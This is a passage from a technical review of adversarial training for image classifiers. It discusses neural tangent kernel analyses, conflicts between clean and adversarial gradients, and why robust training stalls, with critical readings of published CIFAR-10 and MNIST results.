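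An adversarial example is in a similar position, because the attack moves it towards another class while its label stays the same. Ren does not study adversarial training, but by the same arithmetic it could stall. Each time the network begins to fit the neighbours, the attack perturbs them again. If the attack holds their margins at zero, their combined pull stays at 2.5, while the hard point's pull cannot exceed 1. The network cannot fit the hard point until it fits the neighbours robustly or the kernel values between the hard point and its neighbours shrink.

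In Ren's MNIST experiment, the kernel's size changed a lot during training. But after about 30 epochs, the ranking of classes by how strongly training on a given digit affected them was fairly stable.

### Attacks that raise similarity to other classes

If the kernel stays fixed during training, the first-order rule also gives a formula for the trained network's output. Suppose the output starts at zero everywhere. Each step on example $i$ then adds $\eta\, y_i\, \sigma(-m_i) K(x, x_i)$ to the output at $x$. Over the whole of training, this adds up to

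$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, y_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad a_i = \eta \sum_{\text{steps}} \sigma(-m_i) \ge 0.$$

The prediction is thus a weighted vote of the training examples. An example has more weight the longer the network took to fit it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the one-step attack on an input with label $y$ is

$$x' = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, y_i\, \nabla_x K(x, x_i)\Big).$$

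The attack lowers the input's weighted similarity to training examples of its own class, relative to its similarity to examples of the other class. In the two-point example, shifting the first point by 0.09 raises its kernel value with the clean second point from 0.99 to 0.999 and lowers its kernel value with its own clean version from 1.01 to 1.001.

A larger kernel value between examples with different labels means that training on one interferes more with fitting the other, so an attack that raises the loss also tends to make the example harder to fit alongside the other class. This need not hold for every pair, because the attack depends on the weights $a_i$, which accumulate throughout training, while interference depends on how well the network fits each example at that moment.

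Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested whether attacks computed from the kernel work on real networks. They trained with squared loss, which gives an exact formula for the output at time $t$:

$$f_t(x) = K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\lambda K(X, X)\,t}\big)\,Y.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $I$ is the identity matrix. With squared loss, an example's weight can work against its own label, so the comparison to a vote is less exact. An attacker who knows the network's design and the training data can compute this attack before training begins.

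Tsilivis and Kempe used two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, wide enough for the kernel to stay nearly fixed. The networks classified MNIST digits under a perturbation budget of 0.3 and distinguished cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 under a budget of 8/255. The kernel attacks lowered accuracy about as much as FGSM attacks on the network, and eventually drove it to 0%. For the MNIST experiment, Tsilivis and Kempe plot the cosine between the kernel's input gradient and the network's on an axis from 0.7 to 1.

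The starting kernel is a poor guide to more typical networks. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, found that attacks made with the starting kernel of a ResNet-18 did not transfer at all to the fully trained network. For such networks, the kernel's changes during training matter.

### How the kernel changes during adversarial training

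Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They compared kernels by the angle between them, ignoring their size. The kernel turned further from its starting point under adversarial training than under standard training, but settled after a few epochs. The kernel from standard training kept growing and became orders of magnitude larger than the one from adversarial training.

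Tsilivis and Kempe find this unsurprising, since a robust classifier should be more cautious about treating two images as similar. By the first-order rule, a smaller kernel also slows fitting. For two networks that fit the examples equally well, if one had a kernel a hundredth the size of the other's, each step would lower its loss by a hundredth as much. But much of the kernel's growth under standard training came late, so that growth does not explain why adversarial training is slower from the start.

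Loo and colleagues tracked the kernel of a ResNet-18 over 100 epochs of clean and adversarial training, using a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. The kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs under both kinds of training, but the two final kernels were different. The kernel took longer to settle when the budget was 8/255.

They then tested what each kernel could support. They froze it by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its current weights $\theta_t$:

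$$f(x) = (\theta - \theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta_t, x).$$

This model starts with an output of zero, so it keeps only the kernel from the earlier training. Loo and colleagues trained it for another 100 epochs on either clean or adversarial images. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Source of the frozen kernel | Further training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
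|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Clean | 34.11% | 0% |
| Untrained network | Adversarial | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| Standard training | Clean | 85.06% | 41.41% |
| Standard training | Adversarial | 84.85% | 76.15% |
| Adversarial training | Clean | 79.65% | 55.46% |
| Adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.23% | 57.50% |

Ordinary adversarial training, in which the kernel is free to change, gave 81.58% clean and 51.77% robust accuracy.

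With the untrained network's kernel, the model learned something from clean images but nothing useful from adversarial ones. After training on adversarial images, its accuracy on clean images was close to the 10% expected from guessing. This fits the interference explanation, because a kernel that has not adapted to the data may not separate the classes well enough to keep them apart under attack.

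The 76.15% figure is harder to reconcile with it. Adversarial training on this frozen kernel worked far better than ordinary adversarial training, even though the kernel came from a network that had never trained on an adversarial image. Such a kernel might be expected to produce strong interference between attacked images of different classes. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that learning the broad structure of the data first may help, or that training is more stable when only the linear model's weights change.

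The figure may also be too high. Loo and colleagues measured robustness with PGD and warn that nobody has established how well it works against these linearised models. In a small experiment, Tsilivis and Kempe linearised a CIFAR-10 network at the start of adversarial training, after 25 epochs, or after 50. Further adversarial training of the linearised models seemed to stagnate compared with training the full network, and linearising earlier left a wider gap between clean and robust accuracy. Tsilivis and Kempe used a different network and did not reset the output to zero, so their result does not directly contradict that of Loo and colleagues.

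Loo and colleagues trained a network adversarially for ten epochs, then continued training on clean images. With the kernel frozen during this second stage, robust accuracy was 62.09%. When they let the kernel change again, it fell to about 45%. Even a small change in the kernel can therefore undo much of the robustness.

### A second change after the learning rate drops

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. They cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, as Rice and colleagues had done. The kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, stayed nearly still until epoch 100, and then changed sharply again when the learning rate dropped. Loo and colleagues had stopped at epoch 100, so they could not see this second change.

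This is also about when robust overfitting began in Rice and colleagues' experiments and when Lee and colleagues' networks began to fit the hardest images, so these events may be related. A changing kernel could weaken the influence of neighbouring images on the hardest ones, but Li and colleagues did not track individual images and left overfitting to future work.

They found that the early epochs need not use adversarial images. Training on clean images for the first 100 epochs and adversarial images for the rest produced a network about as robust as one trained on adversarial images throughout, in 64% of the time. This supports Loo and colleagues' finding that standard training can produce a kernel suitable for robust classification.

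Both groups also measured kernel specialisation, which is how well the kernel for each class's output matches that class's labels, compared with the kernels for the other outputs. A value of 1 means that it matches no better than average. Loo and colleagues found lower specialisation under adversarial training, and suggest that the network learns features that more classes share. Li and colleagues computed the kernel on the adversarial versions of 500 images and found values close to 1 in robust networks. Sharing features could make a training step on one class affect the others more, but specialisation does not measure whether the effect helps or harms them.

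### The missing measurement

One could test the interference explanation directly by attacking several images, computing the weight gradient of the loss on each adversarial version, and taking the inner products between the gradients of different images. No one appears to have published this measurement, so the explanation is an inference from the first-order rule and from indirect evidence about kernels.

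Li and colleagues come closest to measuring how training on one adversarial example changes the loss on another, but they report summary figures for the kernel, which leaves out the loss. Fort and colleagues measured this effect on clean images. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) and *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) measure conflict between the gradients of different losses rather than different examples.

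Even a direct measurement could be misleading if researchers made it on a plateau. Suppose that the weights have stopped moving and that the loss includes no penalty on large weights. The gradients of all $n$ examples must then add up to zero, which gives

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_{i} g_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} g_i\cdot g_j.$$

On such a plateau, the inner products between the gradients of different examples must be negative on average, unless every gradient is zero. Some interference is therefore certain whether the plateau is caused by contradictory labels, a network that is too small, or something else, so finding interference there would not show that it had caused the plateau.

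The average would also be far too small to detect in a random sample of 500 images, because with 50,000 training examples it is about −1/50,000 of the average squared gradient length.

A better test would compare the gradients of similar images from different classes, with and without an attack, while the adversarial loss is still falling. If interference slows fitting, the gradients should oppose each other more when the images are attacked. The images whose gradients are most strongly opposed should also be among the last that the network fits.

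## When the clean and adversarial gradients of the same example disagree

Many training methods add the losses on the clean and attacked versions of each image. Whether one step can lower both losses depends on the angle between their gradients. The same is true of interference between different examples, but here both inputs are versions of one image.

Let $g_c$ be the clean gradient, which is the weight gradient of the loss on the clean image. Let $g_a$ be the adversarial gradient, which is the weight gradient of the loss on the attacked image, with the perturbation held fixed. For a batch, each is an average over the images. The cosine of the angle between them is

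$$\phi = \frac{g_c \cdot g_a}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### What a wide angle does to a weighted sum

Suppose training minimises $\lambda L_a + (1-\lambda)L_c$, where $L_a$ is the adversarial loss and $L_c$ the clean loss. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the two losses by about

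$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\big[(1-\lambda)\|g_c\|^2 + \lambda\, g_a\cdot g_c\big], \qquad \Delta L_a \approx -\eta\big[\lambda\|g_a\|^2 + (1-\lambda)\, g_a\cdot g_c\big].$$

If the weights are equal and both gradients have length 1, each loss falls by $\eta(1+\phi)/2$. When the gradients are at right angles, this is half the reduction from a step on one loss alone. At $\phi = -0.9$ the reduction is a twentieth of that from a single-loss step, and at $\phi = -1$ neither loss changes. If the adversarial gradient is three times as long as the clean one and $\phi = -0.5$, the step lowers the adversarial loss by $3.75\eta$ but raises the clean loss by $0.25\eta$. Gradients at right angles are therefore a mild problem, and the problem becomes serious only when the cosine is clearly negative.

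The eleven-coordinate example shows how the cosine can become negative. In a linear classifier, the weight gradient on one example is a multiple of the input, so $\phi$ is the cosine between the clean input and the attacked one. With all weights positive, the attack turns the strong coordinate from 1 into 0.8 and each weak one from 0.1 into −0.1, which gives $\phi = 0.78$. A gradient step on either input increases the strong weight, but the two steps move the weak weights in opposite directions. The cosine falls to −0.11 with 100 weak coordinates and to −0.85 with 1,000, so the two gradients conflict more when the classifier can gain more from non-robust features.

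### A projection rule

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* measures conflict by

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,(1-\phi).$$

This mixes the angle with the lengths of the gradients, so $\mu$ can rise while the angle stays the same. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the adversarial gradient is roughly $g_c + H\delta$, where $H$ describes how the clean gradient changes with the input. Expanding $\|g_a - g_c\|^2$ then gives

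$$\mu \approx \tfrac12\Big(\|H\delta\|^2 - \big(\|g_a\|-\|g_c\|\big)^2\Big) \le \tfrac12\|H\delta\|^2,$$

so the upper limit on conflict grows with the square of the perturbation budget. Actual conflict could stay well below the limit. In a test with a linear classifier that told handwritten 1s from 2s, though, $\mu$ did grow almost quadratically as the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.3. Clean and robust accuracy both fell, which the paper blames on the conflict. But a larger budget makes the task harder anyway.

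The proposed remedy replaces the weighted sum with the update

$$g_* = \begin{cases} g_a + \dfrac{\|g_a\|\big(\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2} - \phi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\big)}{\|g_c\|\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\; g_c & \text{if } \phi \le \gamma,\\[2ex] g_c & \text{if } \phi > \gamma. \end{cases}$$

The constant $\gamma$, usually 0.8 or 0.9, is a target cosine. When the cosine between the clean gradient $g_c$ and the adversarial gradient $g_a$ is below $\gamma$, the rule adds just enough clean gradient to bring the update to a cosine of $\gamma$ with $g_c$. When it is above $\gamma$, the rule drops the adversarial gradient and follows the clean one. The rule therefore prioritizes the clean loss, and with $\gamma = 0.8$ its step raises the adversarial loss, to first order, whenever the cosine between the two gradients is below −0.6. The paper motivates the rule with the case $g_a = -g_c$, where a plain average cancels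 to zero and training stalls, but the rule's formula also gives zero in that case.

The table compares the rule, with $\gamma = 0.8$, to an equally weighted sum for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Test | Weighted sum | Projection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.39% | 86.59% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 51.90% | 76.49% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 47.03% | 74.42% |
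| AutoPGD, 8/255 | 39.96% | 63.01% |
| Targeted AutoPGD, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | 53.27% | 53.56% |
| AutoAttack | not reported | 35.17% |

The small network's accuracy drops from 74.42% under PGD to 35.17% under AutoAttack, below the 42.42% that *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* reports for a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. Taken at face value, the PGD figure would put the network level with the best CIFAR-10 models, which needed hundreds of millions of generated images. Accuracy under PGD also falls only to 70.33% when the budget quadruples to 32/255. The large gap between the two attacks and the small drop at the larger budget are both typical signs of gradient masking.

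To rule out masking, the paper also used Square, an attack that needs no gradients, and the projection rule again scored higher, at 73.44% against 68.08%. But a network with no adversarial training scored 70.30% in the same test, so the attack was too weak to rule out masking. The gain in clean accuracy is believable, given how the rule works, but the gain in robustness is not.

### Subtracting the clean gradient

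*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took almost the opposite approach, letting the clean gradient have a negative weight in the update. For each batch, the method combines $g_c$ and $g_a$ with a third gradient, $g_w$, which is computed on the attacked images after a small, temporary change to the weights that raises the loss. Training on $g_w$ alone is an established method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

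For each batch, the program takes a small trial step along each gradient, records how the step changes the margins of the attacked images, and undoes it. It then chooses the combination that should improve those margins most:

$$g_\beta = \beta_c g_c + \beta_a g_a + \beta_w g_w, \qquad \beta_c+\beta_a+\beta_w = 1, \qquad \sqrt{\beta_c^2+\beta_a^2+\beta_w^2} \le R.$$

The radius $R$ limits how uneven the coefficients can be. At its smallest value, about 0.58, all three must equal one third.

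The method nearly always subtracts the clean gradient, although nothing requires it to. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at $R = 0.8$, the clean coefficient was negative in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch and soon in almost all of them. At $R = 1$, the coefficients at the best checkpoints averaged −0.326 for the clean gradient and 0.601 and 0.725 for the other two. The clean average is close to −0.333, the lowest value the constraints allow.

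A negative coefficient does not mean that the update works against the clean loss, because the two adversarial gradients usually point partly along the clean one. The net clean component is

$$p = \frac{g_\beta \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}.$$

Suppose the coefficients are −0.3 for the clean gradient and 0.6 and 0.7 for the two adversarial gradients, each of which contains 0.8 of the clean gradient. Then $p = -0.3 + 1.3 \times 0.8 = 0.74$, so the step still lowers the clean loss about 74% as fast as a purely clean step. The clean loss rises only if $p$ is negative.

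The table gives the average net component over the last 50 of 200 epochs, with the accuracies reached at a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Average $p$ | Batches with negative $p$ | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | – | – | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| AWP | – | – | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 0.732 | 0% | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, $R = 1.0$ | 0.270 | 0.92% | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
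| ExGrad, $R = 1.2$ | 0.145 | 22.28% | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

Even at the largest radius, most late steps still lower the clean loss. Stronger subtraction raises accuracy under PGD but lowers it under AutoAttack, so part of the PGD gain is specific to that attack. Ye and colleagues also picked each checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which biases the PGD results upward. At $R = 0.8$, the AutoAttack gain over AWP is 0.18 points, less than the variation between runs. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the same radius raised clean accuracy from 53.96% to 57.80% and AutoAttack accuracy from 25.78% to 27.53%.

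To test whether the sign matters, they fixed the clean coefficient and let the other two adapt. Lowering it from 0.1 to −0.2 in steps of 0.1 raised PGD accuracy from 55.53% to 57.40% and reduced clean accuracy from 84.91% to 81.17%. They report no AutoAttack figures for these runs. They also tried dropping AWP and combining only the clean and adversarial gradients, which gave 53.37% accuracy under PGD, no better than ordinary PGD training. But when $R = 1$ and the two coefficients sum to one, neither coefficient can be negative, so whether subtraction would help plain PGD training is still untested.

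### Evidence that clean training helps

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that adversarial training misses useful features that clean training would learn. In their example, each class has two features, and 60% of images show both, 20% show only the first and 20% show only the second. Once the network has learned the first feature, learning the second can only help on clean images, but under attack a newly learned feature is still fragile and the attacker can exploit it. With the values they assume, learning the second feature raises the probability of the correct class under attack from 0 to about 0.2 on images that show only that feature, but lowers it from 0.52 to below 0.3 on the much larger group that shows both. The adversarial loss therefore discourages the network from learning the second feature.

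Their remedy is to train a network on clean images first, use its weights as the starting point for adversarial training, and use its predictions on clean images as labels for the adversarial versions. On CIFAR-10 this gave 83.45% clean accuracy and 56.80% accuracy under PGD attack. Each part helped by about a point, since the accuracies fell to 82.50% and 55.72% when training started from random weights, and to 82.20% and 55.34% without the clean network's labels.

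How much clean labels help depends on the size of the network. Zhou and Pei tested five earlier methods with a clean network as the teacher. Under PGD, all five beat ordinary adversarial training on a large Wide ResNet but did worse than it on a ResNet-18. Zhou and Pei suggest that the clean predictions are too hard for a small network to learn. Making the predictions less confident raised PGD accuracy in their own method from 53.40% to 56.81%.

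The effect is stronger in fine-tuning. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained ordinary pretrained networks on new tasks. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on everyday objects, about epoch 25 on car models and past epoch 30 on aircraft models. Longer delays went with worse final networks. They then started with unperturbed images and gradually raised the budget to its full value. For one vision transformer on the aircraft task, this raised clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. On everyday objects, where the fixed budget had worked reasonably well, clean accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.4% but robust accuracy fell from 57.2% to 56.4%. Ngnawé and colleagues note that earlier work on training from scratch found little benefit from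 such a warm-up in ResNets and a clearer benefit in vision transformers.

Clean loss can also rescue adversarial training on random labels, as *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found.

### Early help, late harm?

The clean gradient may help early in training and interfere later, which would reconcile these results. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) supports this for fine-tuning on clean images, where the first steps improved both accuracy and robustness, and later steps improved accuracy but reduced robustness. Li and colleagues' finding is also consistent with this explanation, since they showed that the first 100 epochs of a 200-epoch run can use clean images.

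ExGrad fits less well, because most batches already had a negative clean coefficient in the first epoch, when the clean gradient should have been most useful. But a negative coefficient can go with a positive net component, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks. The method also optimizes only the next update, to most improve the margins of the current attacked images. That update may not be part of the best overall run, since a clean start or a gradual budget changes what the network learns over thousands of steps.

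The studies also differ in their networks, starting weights and datasets, and none varied the sign of the clean coefficient by phase. A difference between phases is plausible, particularly in fine-tuning, but nobody has isolated it.

### Cause or accompaniment

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* tests most directly whether gradient conflict does harm. It added a penalty on the difference between a network's internal features for clean and attacked images, and compared the gradient of this penalty with that of the classification loss. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was near zero, and they had opposite signs for over 40% of the weights, compared with the roughly 50% expected for unrelated gradients.

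The penalty pulls the attacked features towards the clean ones and the clean features towards the attacked ones. Blocking the second pull in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised the average cosine from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21%. Using separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images raised the cosine only to 0.14, but increased the two accuracies to 84.35% and 47.96%. Making both changes gave the highest accuracies, 85.51% and 49.30%. Reducing the conflict was therefore not enough by itself to improve accuracy, although blocking the second pull also weakens the penalty, which could have hidden a benefit.

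Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) found similarly low cosines in *AutoLoRa* between the gradients of the clean and adversarial parts of a TRADES-style loss during fine-tuning. They sent the clean part through a small set of extra weights, so that only the adversarial part updated the main network. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 24.07% to 27.48%. They also changed the learning-rate schedule, the loss weights and the adversarial loss, so the gain may not come from separating the two parts.

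These studies don't show that conflict causes the adversarial loss to level off, because they report test accuracy rather than how well the networks fitted their training examples. Some conflict is also inevitable on a plateau, as with interference between examples. When training on the weighted sum converges, $\lambda g_a + (1-\lambda)g_c = 0$ over the whole training set, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero.

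This explanation has the most difficulty with plain adversarial training, which sets $\lambda = 1$. The clean gradient never enters the update, so a small step lowers the loss on the current attacked images by about $\eta\|g_a\|^2$, whatever the angle between the clean and adversarial gradients. Yet Mądry and colleagues saw small networks stall in this kind of training, and Liu and colleagues saw slow convergence.

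## Adversarial targets that move with the weights

In plain adversarial training, a small weight update lowers the loss on the current attacked images, but the attacker then computes new ones. The loss stays lower on the new images if the worst perturbation has barely changed, but if it has moved to a different part of the allowed perturbation range, the gradient also changes abruptly, and the last step may have moved the weights the wrong way.

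### One weight and one input

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight $\theta$, a single input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$, which falls towards zero as $\theta$ becomes more negative. The attacker may replace the input with any value between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The largest value does the most damage when $\theta$ is positive, and the smallest does when $\theta$ is negative, so the adversarial loss is

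$$g_\varepsilon(\theta) = \begin{cases} \log\big(1 + e^{(1+\varepsilon)\theta}\big) & \text{if } \theta \ge 0,\\ \log\big(1 + e^{(1-\varepsilon)\theta}\big) & \text{if } \theta < 0.\end{cases}$$

The two pieces meet at $\theta = 0$, where the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The loss has a kink there, because its slope is $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ just to the left of zero and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ just to the right.

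| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Slope left of zero | Slope right of zero | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | approaches 0 as $\theta \to -\infty$ |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | approaches 0 as $\theta \to -\infty$ |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.693, at $\theta = 0$ |

If training starts from a positive $\theta$ with a budget of 0.6, gradient descent passes through zero and continues in the right direction because both slopes are positive, but it slows down sharply on the way. Starting from $\theta = 0$, reducing the adversarial loss to 0.1 takes about six times as many small steps as reducing the clean loss to 0.1.

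At a budget of 1.2, the attacker can change the input from 1 to −0.2. A negative $\theta$ now does harm as well, so the minimum is at $\theta = 0$, where the classifier gives every input the same answer. Training with a fixed learning rate does not settle there, because the gradient stays well away from zero however close $\theta$ is to the minimum. A step from just above zero moves $\theta$ down by 1.1 times the learning rate, while a step from just below moves it up by only 0.1 times the learning rate, so undoing one large step takes about eleven small ones.

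### Why gradients need not vanish

The same thing can happen in a network with millions of weights. Liu and colleagues assume that the clean loss is smooth, in the sense that its weight gradient changes by at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ per unit of movement in the weights and at most $L_{\theta x}$ per unit of change in the input. They then prove that the gradient of the adversarial loss $L_\varepsilon$ satisfies

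$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

The first term shrinks to nothing as the two sets of weights come together, as it would in standard training. The second does not. It is there because the worst perturbation for $\theta_1$ and the worst perturbation for $\theta_2$ can lie on opposite sides of the budget, up to $2\varepsilon$ apart, even when the weights are almost the same. In the one-weight example, $L_{\theta x}$ is 1/2 at $\theta = 0$, so the bound allows a jump of $\varepsilon$, and the slope does jump by exactly $\varepsilon$. (ReLU networks break the smoothness assumption. Allowing for that adds constants to the bound, but the term in $\varepsilon$ remains.)

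A second result, under the same assumptions, concerns the size of the gradient late in training. With a fixed step size chosen to suit the length of the run, standard training brings the gradient to zero. For adversarial training, the proof only limits how often the gradient is large. In a long run, its length exceeds $c\,\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ at no more than a fraction $4/(c-2)^2$ of the updates, which is at most a quarter of them when $c = 6$. (Liu and colleagues print a denominator of $c^2 - 2c + 4$, but the last step of their proof gives this weaker bound.) The theorem leaves open whether the gradient vanishes in adversarial training.

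### The first and last 2,000 updates

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from zero to 8/255. With random starting weights, the average loss was between 2.303 and 2.307 at every budget, about the same as uniform guessing would give, so every run starts close to a constant classifier.

During the first 2,000 updates, networks trained with a larger adversarial budget had smaller gradients. Their weights moved a shorter distance from their starting point, and their robust error on the training images fell more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, larger budgets instead produced larger gradients. The gradient was almost zero in the network trained on clean images, while the weights of the other networks were still fluctuating when training ended. Networks trained on MNIST behaved the same way over their first and last 500 updates.

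Only the late behaviour matches the theorems about jumping gradients. The early plateau looks more like the slope of 0.2 in the one-weight example, where the attack removes most of the difference the classifier could learn from. Even the late measurements are ambiguous, because they come from small batches. If a network has not fitted all its examples, the gradients on individual batches stay nonzero even at the minimum of a smooth loss.

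Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the attack moves with the weights. They took trained networks, shifted the weights by the same amount in two opposite directions, attacked the training images at both points and compared the perturbations. When the shift was along a random direction, the two sets of perturbations were very similar and robust error hardly changed. The perturbations differed much more, and robust error rose steeply, when the shift was along the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. That curvature also increased with the perturbation budget. In a trained network, then, the targets move mainly when the weights shift along a few directions.

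### Dead neurons and gradual budgets

Some networks never leave the early plateau. A ReLU unit is dead if its input is negative for every training image, so it always outputs zero. Adversarial training favours dead units because an attacker cannot change their output. If a whole layer dies, the layers after it receive the same input for every image and the layers before it receive no gradient. The network then stays stuck, giving every image the same prediction. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens when the network is narrow and the perturbation budget is large.

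Their remedy is to start with a budget of zero and gradually raise it to its full value. The table compares a constant budget with one that rises linearly. Robust error is the error on test images attacked with 100 steps of AutoPGD.

| Network and full budget | Schedule | Clean test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | Constant | 1.56% | 15.18% |
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | Rising | 1.06% | 13.91% |
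| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 28.25% | 58.18% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Rising | 23.56% | 57.74% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 18.62% | 57.26% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Rising | 18.55% | 55.69% |

The ResNet18 gained about 1.6 points of robustness, far more than the variation between runs. The VGG network, an older convolutional design, gained mostly in clean accuracy. On MNIST, robust error improved by about as much as it varied between runs, but the rising budget also made training work over a wider range of learning rates. Raising the learning rate gradually, with the budget held constant, did not give the same benefit. At the higher rates, training sometimes worked well and sometimes failed to converge.

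Small networks give the clearest evidence about fitting. LeNets at a quarter and an eighth of the usual width failed to converge on MNIST with a constant perturbation budget of 0.4, but they trained successfully and reached competitive robust accuracy when the budget rose during training. They were therefore large enough to represent a useful robust classifier, but the constant budget kept training from finding it. The small networks in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues may have stalled at least partly for the same reason.

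### Random labels

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* separates what a network can fit from what training can reach by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so that a network could fit the images only by memorising each one. The researchers then trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, using ten steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

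With true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and attacked. With random labels, TRADES still reached nearly 100% on both, but PGD training failed to converge. This difference is surprising because the two methods perform similarly on true labels.

The table gives accuracies for TRADES. Augmentation here means random crops and flips.

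| Labels | Regularisation | Clean training accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | 99.73% | 99.65% | 37.47% |
| True | Augmentation | 99.57% | 97.03% | 45.37% |
| Random | None | 99.80% | 99.55% | 0.15% |
| Random | Augmentation | 99.36% | 86.10% | 0.24% |
| Random | Augmentation and weight decay | 99.25% | 69.62% | 0.24% |

When the labels are random, augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together lower robust accuracy by about 30 points but barely affect accuracy on clean images. With the true labels, augmentation lowers accuracy by less than three points. The researchers conclude that regularisation does not significantly affect a network's ability to memorise adversarial examples, which holds for the true labels but is hard to accept for random ones.

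PGD training failed to converge on random labels even with two larger networks, a one-step attack, three optimisers, two learning rates and different learning-rate schedules. Reducing the perturbation budget to 1/255 helped, but training still failed at 2/255 and above. The contrast between PGD training and TRADES also appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other network designs and under an $\ell_2$ budget, although TRADES did not quite reach 100% on SVHN.

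PGD training failed even when only 80% of the labels were random. In that run, the correctly and incorrectly labelled images had gradients of almost the same length, whereas in standard training the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at first. The researchers suggest that the unstable gradients from the wrong labels drowned out the useful ones.

### The same loss by a different route

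Early in TRADES training, the penalty on the difference between clean and attacked predictions had a much smaller gradient than the clean loss, so the clean loss dominated. For about 25 epochs, clean accuracy rose but robust accuracy did not. The penalty's gradient then grew, and the network began to fit the attacked images too.

PGD training has no such first stage. The researchers measured how its gradient changes when the starting weights move a short way in a random direction and the attack is recomputed. The PGD gradient changed abruptly even for small movements, while the gradients of TRADES and of the clean loss changed smoothly. In PGD training, gradients on the same data also changed direction more from one epoch to the next. The researchers prove a bound with the same $2\varepsilon$ term as Liu and colleagues' bound, under weaker assumptions. The theory alone does not explain why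 TRADES does better, because the TRADES loss has a similar bound whose constant cannot be compared with the one for PGD.

They then gave PGD training a first stage of its own by minimising

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(f_\theta(x), y) + \gamma \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y),$$

with $\gamma$ rising gradually from 0 to 1. This time training on random labels converged.

By the end of that run, $\gamma$ is 1 and the clean loss has disappeared, so the network is minimising the same loss that PGD training failed to minimise when it used that loss from the start. The network, images and labels were also the same. The network therefore had enough capacity for a solution, but gradient descent reached it with only one of the two training procedures. This is much stronger evidence than a proof about how many weights a network needs.

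It is less clear that moving targets were the obstacle. The first stage also gives the network time to learn features, and Loo and colleagues' results with frozen kernels suggest that features from clean training can work well for robust classification. Phasing in the attack could have worked for that reason, even if the gradients had been stable. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects, for instance by recomputing the attack less often and changing nothing else.

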